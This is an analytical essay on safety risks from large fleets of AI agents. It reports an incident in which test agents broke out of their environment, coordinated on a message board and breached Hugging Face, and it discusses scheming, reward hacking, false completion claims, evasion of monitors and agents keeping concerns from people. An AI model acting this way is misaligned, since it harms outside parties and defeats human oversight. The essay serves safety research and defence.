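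The two counts also measure different behaviour. AISI counted any unsanctioned action against a real target, including failed attempts, while the 700 are agents that joined one attack. OpenAI's agents had to break out of a closed environment to reach the internet, whereas AISI deliberately gave its agents access. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that AISI hadn't explicitly told its agents what they were forbidden to do there. Both organisations had switched off some safeguards, but not necessarily the same ones.

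Most of the 700 agents joined after one agent succeeded, so their decisions were not independent, and the total might have been far lower if that agent had failed. They are therefore weaker evidence about the chance of another such attack than 700 separate incidents would be. AISI's ten runs have the same problem to a lesser degree, because some of its agents were in contact.

### Sudden turns without a hidden goal

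Anderson argues that a fleet can become dangerous even if no model in it has a lasting secret goal. A particular situation can produce a goal, such as a strong drive to pass a test that has turned out to be impossible. Copies of the same model in that situation are likely to develop the same goal. If they can also influence one another, a large group may change its behaviour within hours, which Anderson calls a "sudden turn". Developers who had tested single agents in other situations and found no hidden goals would have no warning.

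He describes two ways this could happen. Agents can pass ideas to one another, as they did on the message board, or many agents can come across the same feature of a shared environment, such as a file in a company's code, that changes how each of them behaves. In the second case, the agents don't need to contact one another, so the failures can all happen at once.

On 19 July, agents that ran on a different internal model, in a separate test, found material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access. Most of the agents in the attack had stopped a week before, but what they left behind could still influence new ones. An organisation that stops every misbehaving agent therefore also has to clean up the environment.

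The experiments Anderson cites on how influence spreads between agents give mixed evidence about the risk. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas pass between agents and, by his account, found the risk easy to mitigate at present. He suggests that ideas invented for an experiment may spread less well than ones that emerge in a real group of agents. That is possible, but it doesn't show that the defences would have failed in July. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied influence through subliminal associations, which a message can carry without visible signs in its content. Anderson expects this kind of spread to be much harder to filter or monitor. Research on the subject goes back at least to Lee and Tiwari (2024), who studied malicious instructions that agents pass on to other agents.

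A simple model from the study of epidemics shows why a defence that works in a small test might fail in a large fleet. Suppose each misbehaving agent's messages reach n other agents, and each of these joins in with probability a. On average, one agent then recruits

R = n·a

others. If R is below 1, the spread dies out, and one initial case leads to about 1/(1 − R) cases in total. If R is above 1, it may still die out by luck, but otherwise it reaches a share z of the fleet, where

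z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

The table assumes that every agent can read the same message board and that a is 0.1%.

| Agents on the board | 100 | 500 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Agents that misbehave after one initial case | 1.1 on average | 2 on average | about 1,600 if it takes hold | nearly all if it takes hold |

If a filter stops three-quarters of the recruitment, R falls from 2 to 0.5 in a fleet of 2,000 agents, and the spread dies out. In a fleet of 5,000, R falls only to 1.25, and more than a third of the agents can still join. A defence that works in the laboratory can therefore still allow a large outbreak in a bigger fleet of the same agents.

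Real agents differ in how easily others can influence them, and a filter may block the most persuasive messages first, so the numbers are only illustrative. But the model shows a disadvantage of scale that the pooling argument omits. If all agents share a channel, each misbehaving agent has more potential recruits in a larger fleet. An organisation can avoid this by dividing the agents into isolated groups. It can still pool the supervisors, because the same people can supervise agents that have no contact with one another. OpenAI had intended even stricter isolation, but the shared package store undermined it.

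Anderson also expects groups of misbehaving agents to become more ambitious over time, because an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help and so has more reason to recruit others. The incident only partly supports this. The agents did look for help when they were stuck, but even after breaking into another company, they kept trying to pass their tests.

His argument doesn't imply that every shared situation is dangerous. He considers correlated failures of this kind less risky than agents that had planned all along to act together. But they are a problem for any safety argument that relies only on the absence of lasting hidden goals. The damage they do also depends on what share of the agents has to fail before anything serious happens.

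### Whether a joint failure is easier to notice

Seven hundred misbehaving agents would probably be much easier to notice than one. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents and auditors picked 100 at random, they would have a 97% chance of including at least one of the 700 attackers. If only one agent had misbehaved, the chance of including it would be 0.5%. A joint failure also leaves more traces. In early July, the agents' traffic took the package store out of service, which one agent could hardly have done.

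People noticed several of these traces, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Staff saw the message board in May, and in June they connected suspicious network activity with the tests and the board. But after the outage in July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise that the board existed or that communication between agents mattered. OpenAI treated the intrusion as a security problem, closed the known holes and restarted the tests. The new agents had a message board within about a day. As with Waymo's update for school buses, the repair removed only one of the causes.

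Almost ten weeks passed between the first message in May and the day OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. It made the connection partly by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison, 2026).

AISI noticed its much smaller incident on 28 July, within three days of the start of the tests, when it saw unusual data leaving its systems. According to Cyber Daily, it began an investigation within an hour. OpenAI had disclosed its own incident a week earlier, which probably helped AISI's staff recognise what kind of failure such signs could mean, and that recognition may matter more than the size of the failure.

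None of the 1,200 agents alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts and found that between three and six had considered it. If each agent had independently had even a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance of none doing so would have been about six in a million. Some said that reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no way to do it. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, where only other agents would read them. Contact between agents can therefore make a joint failure harder to notice, because it gives them an alternative to telling a person. An organisation could at least give every agent an easy way to reach a person, though this incident doesn't show that the agents would have used it.

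A joint failure can also be hard to see if each agent's part looks harmless. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had evaded its monitoring by dividing an espionage campaign into innocent-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors that examine one agent at a time fail against this tactic. In the July attack, by contrast, many of the steps would have looked suspicious on their own.

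The attack's speed also made supervision difficult. Agents could run commands on a Hugging Face server less than 12 hours after it first disclosed data. A daily audit would have come too late to prevent this, and people couldn't have read 100 transcripts of that length in a day without help from language models.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made that judgment in hindsight, after learning the details of the incident. An alert alone wouldn't have been enough, since the alert in June led to a decision to let the tests continue. The more important change may be that OpenAI now expects the people who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

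## Many research agents and one safety verdict

In the fleets described so far, each agent had its own job, and a supervisor could judge one agent's work without looking at the rest. Some fleets instead produce evidence for a single decision. AI companies increasingly use agents for safety research, and they may come to rely on the results of hundreds of agents to decide whether their next AI system is safe to release. If those results share a flaw, the decision can be wrong even if reviewers find each piece of research convincing.

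Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) set out this argument for AISI in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They imagine a series of ever more capable AI systems. Agents running on the current system work with human researchers to study the next one. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next system isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is reassuring, the company deploys the new system, which then helps to assess its successor.

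The argument is about the danger of an honest mistake that nobody notices. It assumes that the current agents are not scheming, so it doesn't depend on who is right in the dispute between Barak and his critics. It also sets aside the case where the research fails and everyone knows it.

### Research without an answer key

Bowkis and colleagues call a research task crisp if experts can readily agree on whether the result is right, as with proving a theorem. Other tasks are fuzzy, because nobody can state exactly what makes an answer good. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. The argument concerns fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

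Safety research involves many judgment calls because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. They can test whether a system is better at mathematics by giving it problems, but they can't put it in a position to cause a disaster and watch what it does. So they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the model, or experiments on weaker models that they have deliberately made to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the real system. Even an agent that only runs tests makes many smaller judgments about which behaviour to look for, how realistic to make the situation and how to interpret an ambiguous response.

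Scientists have often stayed wrong about such questions for decades. Most 19th-century physicists believed light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after experiments and a new theory contradicted it. Science usually recovers because later work exposes earlier mistakes. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, the correction may come only after the company has deployed a dangerous system. Companies do learn about everyday misbehaviour from systems in use, so this concern applies mainly to a system that would do serious harm before anyone could withdraw it.

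### Why the remaining errors are hard to find

Training research agents on human approval discourages the errors that reviewers catch but not the ones they miss. Suppose that out of 1,000 research reports, 100 contain an obvious error and another 100 contain a subtle one. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. If training reduces each kind of error by the percentage that reviewers catch, the next 1,000 reports will contain 10 obvious errors and 80 subtle ones.

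| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with an error | 200 | 90 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 110 | 25 |
| Errors that get through | 90 | 65 |
| Share of errors caught | 55% | 28% |

Errors have fallen by 55%, but the reviewers see a fall of 77%, so they will overestimate how much the agents have improved.

Fewer errors get through in this example than before, so selection alone doesn't make automated research worse. Bowkis and colleagues give several further reasons to expect problems. Agents can produce far more research than people, so the total number of errors may rise while reviewers have less time for each report. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the system under study that it is being tested. And research on very capable systems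 may eventually rest on arguments that people can't follow.

They cite evidence of current agents trying to appear successful, but people caught those attempts. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The claim that such errors will become too subtle to catch is a prediction.

The errors that survive may also be related. Agents that share weights, training data and a reward signal have the same biases, human reviewers share biases too, and fields share methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each find the next system safe but all rely on the same theory of how language models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers can be wrong.

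Such connections can stay hidden until circumstances change. If a new system learned to influence its own training, the conclusions of every paper that relied on this being impossible would fail at once. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* compared this to the models banks used before 2008, which estimated how loans would default together using data from years when house prices had only risen.

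### Ten passed tests and one shared flaw

Suppose a safe system passes every test and an unsafe one passes each test with probability one third. Each pass is then three times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. If the tests are independent, these ratios multiply, so ten passes favour "safe" by 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1.

Now suppose there is a chance s that the tests share a flaw that makes every system pass them all. Perhaps a system can recognise the tests and behaves well whenever it does. An unsafe system can then pass n tests either because of the flaw or by luck, and the ratio becomes

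1 / [s + (1 − s)(1/3)ⁿ]

| Tests passed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | 3 | 27 | 243 | 59,049 | 3.5 billion |
| 1% chance of a shared flaw | 2.9 | 21 | 71 | 99.8 | 100 |
| 5% chance of a shared flaw | 2.7 | 12 | 18.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

With a 5% chance of a shared flaw (s = 0.05), ten passes favour "safe" by about 20 to 1. The ratio can never exceed 1/s, so another 90 tests of the same kind would raise it by less than 0.01. Reducing the chance of the flaw to 1% would raise the ratio to about 100. Someone who initially thought the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe should still put the chance that it is unsafe at 1 in 21. Treating the tests as independent would give 1 in 59,050, even if every result were reported accurately.

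Unanimous results can even weaken the case for safety as they accumulate. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography. Suppose the tests in the example are noisier, so that a safe system passes each one only 90% of the time, and the chance of a flaw is still 5%. Five passes out of five favour "safe" by about 11 to 1, but ten out of ten favour it by less than 8 to 1, and twenty out of twenty by about 3 to 1. Even a safe system should have failed a test or two by then, so an unbroken run suggests that the tests are faulty. Nine passes and one failure would favour "safe" by more than 1,100 to 1, because the failure shows that the tests can detect something.

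Researchers can get similar reassurance without waiting for a failure by running the same tests on a system they know is unsafe. The tests are useless if that system passes. If it fails, this particular flaw becomes less likely, although the new system might be better at recognising tests than the comparison system.

### Agents that reduced ten known failures

The best evidence that agents can do useful safety research comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In it, agents tried to reduce ten known faults of language models, including deception, leaks of private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about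 half an hour, received a score and read what the other agents had tried before proposing the next one.

The score came from three to five public tests for each fault. On each test, it measured how much of the distance to a perfect result the method had covered:

share of the gap closed = (score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and did nothing on a third therefore scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 33%. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know that each fault had an additional hidden test.

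The best methods reduced all ten faults, improved results on every hidden test, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, closer to the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it brought that version to 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. Both scores cover only the ten faults.

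The agents also beat human researchers, though the comparison favoured the agents. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and they took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it includes some luck.

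The agents' work was often very similar. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own corrected answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation. If either approach has a side effect that the tests don't measure, nearly all the methods for that fault share it. Reading one another's results on a shared forum seemed to help the agents. When the researchers removed the forum, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though they tried this only once. But the forum could also spread a mistaken idea to all five agents.

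A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and none of these became a method that the study reports. In most of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8, the model that the agents ran on, checked the monitor's findings, so the 2.4% rate leaves out any cheating that the model doesn't recognise.

### Two open-ended research questions

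Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions that have no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas of language models and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model's input no longer resembles its training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and separate computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

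They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves and had begun with ideas like the authors' own, but they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

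One of these mistakes would be especially dangerous in a safety assessment. After a few signals failed to detect changes in the data, the agent concluded that no signal could detect them, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". An agent would make the same leap if it looked for scheming in a few ways, found none and concluded that there was none.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the study's main authors are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the results don't depend on a single model. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three agents across 13 areas of computer science and also found that weak experiments were the main problem. It reports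 fabricated results as well, whereas Kirgis and colleagues found no significant deception in the final papers. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often fail to reach the key decisions that human researchers made, although a different decision isn't always worse.

These studies support only part of AISI's argument. They show that agents do poorly when success is hard to define, but the reviewers easily recognized the poor work. However, those reviewers had spent months on the same questions, which few readers of a safety assessment will have done.

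### How easily people can check the work

The main experiments by Anthropic and by Kirgis and colleagues used the same model, so the type of task probably explains much of the difference in results.

| | Reducing a known fault | Answering an open question | Judging the next system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | A higher score on chosen tests | A paper that experts would accept | A correct estimate of the risk |
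| Feedback during the work | A score after each attempt | Reviews of drafts | Only indirect evidence |
| Who can check the result | An automatic evaluator | Experts on the question | Nobody, before release |
| Result with Claude Opus 4.8 | All ten faults reduced | Both papers rejected | Not tested |

Optimists think researchers can move much of the work into the left-hand column. Jan Leike of Anthropic argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that many parts of safety research already have a usable measure of progress. He adds that instead of aligning a superintelligence themselves, people need only a trustworthy automated researcher as good as they are, and that they will be able to read and understand its work. Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He argues that much of the field resembles normal science, which people have a good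 record of evaluating, but that its conceptual work will be harder to judge.

Better measures make each task in the left-hand column safer to delegate. But someone still has to decide whether the ten faults are the right ones, and what a good score on all ten implies about a system that may have other faults. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is limited by faults that have no test yet.

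### Human researchers share assumptions too

Human researchers can also share a mistake, as physicists did when they believed in the aether. AI safety researchers read many of the same papers and use the same tests. Anthropic's agents settled on similar methods largely because they followed that literature, so some of their correlation came from people. A language model rated the novelty of ideas for two of the faults, giving the human ideas 36 and 41 and the agents' winning methods 39 and 42. By that measure the agents were no less original, though original ideas can still rest on a shared mistake.

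Bowkis and colleagues agree that human research has the same weakness, but claim that automation makes it worse because agents share weights and training as well as assumptions. This is plausible, since language models' errors are much more alike than human forecasters' errors, but nobody has measured the effect in safety research. In the ten-test example, the ceiling of 20 to 1 applies equally to tests run by people. If automation raised the chance of a shared flaw from 5% to 10%, the ceiling would fall to 10 to 1, and more research of the same kind could not raise it again. If agents instead had time to test assumptions that people had always taken for granted, the ceiling would rise.

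Another commenter on LessWrong expects people to allow for unreliable research by giving each AI-written paper less weight. Millions of them might then count for no more than thousands of human papers, and the main loss would be in productivity. But discounting each paper doesn't correct for a flaw they share. Suppose an assessor halves the weight of each test, so that a pass favours "safe" by 1.5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Three passes then give about 3 to 1, which is too cautious, since the right answer with a 5% chance of a shared flaw is 12 to 1. Twenty passes give more than 3,300 to 1, which is far too confident, since the right answer is 20 to 1.

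### What could reduce the risk

One of the two main remedies that Bowkis and colleagues consider is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to harder ones. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then design a new test that reveals whether a system is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns the wrong thing. People also can't check how well the skill has carried over unless they can judge the harder task themselves.

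The other approach is to divide a hard judgment into smaller ones. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until the dispute narrows to one point that a person can decide. This works best when the claim follows logically from its parts. A safety assessment combines many uncertain and related estimates, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no method of this kind that combines them properly. Some of the smaller questions also still require judgment, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a real one.

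Leike suggests having models replicate their most interesting results many times, but this mainly catches random errors, as repeated runs of one monitor do. The AISI paper proposes having an agent condense a large body of research into a few highly informative studies that people can read closely. The agent would succeed if a second agent could predict the original conclusions from those studies. That would make review easier, but if the original conclusions share a flaw, a good condensed version will reproduce it.

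Assessors can also map which results depend on which assumptions. One of the replies on LessWrong describes a prototype that shows reviewers when several projects use the same dataset, so that they know what to discount if the data turn out to be bad. Its developer didn't yet find it useful enough to adopt. Such a map includes only the connections somebody has noticed, so an assessor still has to allow for others, as with the 5% in the example.

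The most practical proposal is to test the whole process with planted errors. One team instructs an agent to hide mistakes in a collection of research, and another team tries to find them with the help of other agents. Reid and colleagues recommend the same check for people who approve agents' actions. The test would measure how many of the planted mistakes reviewers catch, which would replace some of the guesswork about how reliable they are. The result would probably overstate their reliability, because the first team can plant only the kinds of mistake that it or its agent can think of.

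## Mixing different models: what diversity can and cannot protect against

An organisation worried about a shared flaw can try to make its agents and safeguards less alike by buying models from several companies, training its own in different ways, or having one kind of system check another. This protects against harm that requires many systems to fail. But it can increase the risk of harm that a single system could cause, because each new kind of system might be dangerous.

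### A simple model of mixed deployment

Suppose an organisation runs many different models, and call a model dangerous if it would deliberately cause harm given the chance. The models share much of their training, so they have a common tendency, which is dangerous with probability p. Each model independently departs from that tendency with probability ε, so a fraction ε of the models are safe when the tendency is dangerous, and the same fraction are dangerous when the tendency is safe.

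Let x be the share of models that are dangerous, and let the chance of a catastrophe be c·x^η. Here c is the chance if every model is dangerous, and η (eta) sets how steeply the chance rises as more of them are. With many models, x is close to 1 − ε if the common tendency is dangerous and close to ε if it is safe. The expected harm is therefore

H = c[p(1 − ε)^η + (1 − p)ε^η]

If p = 0.1, c = 1 and η = 3, H is 0.1 when the models are all alike (ε = 0). When ε = 0.2, the first term is 0.1 × 0.512 and the second is 0.9 × 0.008, so H falls to about 0.058, and diversity has reduced the risk by more than 40%.

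More diversity helps only up to a point. H reaches its minimum of 0.056 at ε = 0.25 and then rises. At ε = 0.5, each model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and H is 0.125, higher than with no diversity.

The risk rises again because ε also changes each model's own chance of being dangerous, which is

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

With ε = 0.2, this chance is 0.26 instead of 0.10. The organisation has lowered the risk of catastrophe by using models that are more than twice as likely to be dangerous. A developer faces this trade if it already uses its safest training method everywhere and can only get variety from worse ones. The trade lowers the risk for η = 3, leaves it unchanged for η = 2, and raises it from 0.10 to 0.26 for η = 1.

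### Diversity among equally safe models

An organisation may instead be able to choose among several models that are each 10% likely to be dangerous. For that probability to stay at 10% as ε rises, p must fall according to p = (0.1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.1, p reaches zero and the models are independent. The table shows the expected harm for a large number of models.

| | All alike (ε = 0) | Partly alike (ε = 0.05) | Independent (ε = 0.1) |
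|---|---|---|---|
| η = 3 | 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.001 |
| η = 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| η = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

If the models are all alike, either all of them are dangerous or none are, so η makes no difference. If they are independent, about a tenth of them are dangerous in every case, and the harm is 0.1^η.

In the middle column, any two models have a correlation of 0.47, about what Chen found between recent models' errors on easier exam questions. This value is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation between models' hidden intentions. For η = 3, models with this correlation would cut the expected harm by about half, whereas independent models would cut it by 99%. The 99% cut also requires many models. With five independent models, the expected harm is about 0.009 instead of 0.001.

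With η = 3, the formula describes a simple safeguard in which an organisation picks three agents at random from a large mixed fleet, one to write some code and two to review it. The chance that all three are dangerous is x³. Diversity lowers this chance but doesn't reduce the proportion of dangerous agents in the fleet.

### How many systems have to fail

With only a few systems, it is easier to count how many must be dangerous before anything serious happens. The next table covers five systems, each 10% likely to be dangerous, with the same moderate correlation as before.

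| Dangerous systems needed | All alike | Correlation of 0.47 | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 27% | 41% |
| 2 | 10% | 7.7% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 10% | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 10% | 4.3% | 0.001% |

If one dangerous system is enough to cause harm, five independent systems are about four times as risky as five copies of the same one (1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%, compared with 10%). If all five have to be dangerous, independence nearly eliminates the risk. With partial diversity, the organisation takes on a little over half of the extra risk in the first row and gets a little over half of the reduction in the last. But the remaining 4.3% in the last row is still thousands of times the risk with independent systems.

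Some threats belong in the first row. A single agent with access to secret data can leak it, and nobody can take it back. One agent can also copy a model's weights to an outside server, hide a security hole in widely used software, or corrupt the data that will train later models. Contact between agents makes this worse. In July 2026, one agent found a way into Hugging Face that was soon available to hundreds of others. Sabotage of research may also need only a few dangerous agents, if a small share of false results can mislead everyone who builds on them.

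For many everyday errors, η is close to 1. For example, if each faulty agent sends its own wrong invoices, the total damage is proportional to the number of faulty agents. In such cases, mixing models doesn't change the average damage, but it makes a day with very high damage less likely.

Harm that other systems can expose or block belongs near the bottom of the table. If several models review code for a hidden back door, one honest reviewer can point to it, and a person can then check. If dangerous models deliberately do badly on a test of their abilities, one honest model of similar ability will reveal what they could have done. Honest agents can also preserve logs, report a conspiracy or contradict a false account. People who favour mixed deployment expect such cases to matter most, so that a few honest models do more good than a few dangerous ones do harm. That depends on whether honest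 agents report what they find and whether anyone acts on it.

Simultaneous failures also do disproportionate harm when they overload supervisors. If M agents request help at once, the last one waits roughly in proportion to M, so their total waiting time grows with M². Suppose a defect stops all 10,000 agents in a fleet that runs on one model. If the fleet ran on four unrelated models with 2,500 agents each, such stoppages would be four times as frequent, but each would cause a sixteenth as much waiting, so total waiting would fall by three-quarters. Mixing models reduces the harm from model defects, but not from a power cut that affects every self-driving car on the street, whatever software it runs.

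### When everyone chooses the best model

Organisations can end up with too little diversity even if each one chooses sensibly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a model of two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

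If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas with its own recruiter it would usually get that recruiter's first choice. When the two rankings disagree about who is best, the recruiter's first choice can be better on average than the algorithm's second choice, even if the algorithm is slightly more accurate.

In a small example of this result, three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. Both follow the Mallows model, in which each additional pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. The table gives the average value of the person each firm hires.

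| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Each firm hires better people with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore choose it and get 2.236 each, although they would have got 2.241 each if both had used their recruiters.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold:

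- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about first place, the first choice in each is still better on average than its second choice.
- The firm that hires second does better if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking.

The proof starts with an algorithm as accurate as the recruiters. By the first condition, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm prefers its own recruiter. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, the firm eventually does equally well with either. By the second condition, a firm with a recruiter does worse against a competitor with the algorithm than against one with a recruiter. So at that level of accuracy, both firms do worse if they both use the algorithm than if they both use recruiters. With a slightly more accurate algorithm, both firms prefer the algorithm but are still worse off than if both used recruiters.

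The same reasoning applies to monitors. A supervisor with time to read two agents' records can take the two most suspicious records on one monitor's list or the top record from each of two monitors. Using two monitors can be better even if the second is a little less accurate. The danger of relying on one monitor exists in ordinary operation, unlike a shared defect that only appears in a crisis.

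The loss can be very small, though. In the example it is about 0.2%. In one case that Kleinberg and Raghavan computed, with three firms and four candidates, it is the difference between 0.551 and 0.552, and in another it is about 4%. Under the Plackett–Luce model, another common model of noisy rankings, a shared ranking does no harm. Under certain conditions with 15 candidates, sharing is better than using an equally accurate independent ranking.

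*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) puts a limit on the loss. When each firm chooses for itself, the firms together get at least half the total value that the best possible choice of rankings would give. This holds for any number of firms and sources of advice, provided that no candidate has negative value and each source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg of the earlier paper.)

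A factor of two is reassuring for hiring, but the second condition assumes there are no blind spots, the failures that matter most for a fleet. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the loss has no upper limit if rankings can be arbitrarily biased.

### Different models from the same data

Another way to get diversity is to train several models on the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask how often all of them will make the same mistake. They separate two causes. The data may lack the information needed for a particular case, or the random choices made during training may have turned out badly.

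Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group that a model can judge correctly only if its training data include at least one member. With 1,000 randomly chosen examples, the chance that the group is missing is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it is missing, models trained on those examples will all tend to fail on the group, however many models there are. Only more data can reduce this risk. Lowering the chance of a joint failure to γ takes about ln(1/γ) times as many examples, which is 4.6 times as many for 1% and 6.9 times for 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid an increase of this kind.

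Giving each model its own half of the data doesn't solve this problem. Each half lacks the group 61% of the time, and both lack it 37% of the time, the same as before. But splitting can help with errors averaged over all cases. Under idealised assumptions, two models trained on separate halves have a lower guaranteed rate of joint error than one model trained on everything. Each model is individually weaker, so splitting makes sense only if a joint failure is much worse than a single one.

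If the random choices in training are to blame, repeating the training does help. Let q be one model's chance of error on a case, and let ρ here be the chance that training on different data, with the same random choices, would change the answer. For q below one half, the chance that k separately trained models all fail is at most

(2q + √ρ)^k

for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible data sets. With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, five models all fail at most 0.24% of the time on at least 90% of data sets. But it takes a great deal of data to make a training method this stable, and Cohen and colleagues recommend simply giving each model its own data when the number of models is small.

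The theorems cover yes-or-no classification, not language models that write code or act over many hours. Still, language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they could all get a question wrong if that text answers it wrongly or not at all. The theorems also fit findings that averaging repeated answers from one model removes the random errors and leaves the consistent ones.

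Experiments with separately written software have had similar results. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson had programmers independently write the same missile-defence program and found that the programs failed together more often than they would have by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repetition by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in which five coding agents running on 23 models wrote 48 versions of the program in three programming languages. Diversity helped, but many versions again failed together, and their failures were far from independent. The repetition is reported in a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed.

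*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a more discouraging result from simulated financial markets. When the markets received misleading information, language models made the tracking error five to seven times as large as in a baseline with only random noise, because the models erred together. The paper attributes this mainly to the models' shared assumptions and concludes that adding models from more providers doesn't address them. Traders in a market react to the same prices, so their errors may be more alike than those of office agents with separate tasks.

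An organisation therefore can't measure the diversity of its models by counting suppliers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing how the models behave, then checking whether the comparison predicts the joint failures that matter. For monitors, that means running all the candidates on the same recorded failures and counting the failures that they all miss.

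### Several lines of defence

Safeguards are the most natural place for diversity, because harm gets through only if all of them fail. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes this approach for early systems with roughly the abilities of a human expert. The company would train a model, then use about half a dozen largely independent methods to look for signs of misalignment. These include looking for telltale features inside the model, testing it outside its usual role as an assistant, and trying to provoke bad behaviour. After release, people and automated systems would keep monitoring it.

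If any method gives a clear warning, the company tries to find the cause, then retrains from an earlier stage. It repeats this until a model passes everything, or changes its plans if the attempts keep failing in the same way. In an early example given by Anthropic, tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 revealed cheating on coding tasks, and changes to the training partly corrected it.

How much a pass is worth depends on how often training goes wrong. Let u be the chance that an attempt produces a misaligned model and e the chance that such a model evades every method. If all aligned models pass and each attempt is independent, the chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is

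ue / (1 − u + ue)

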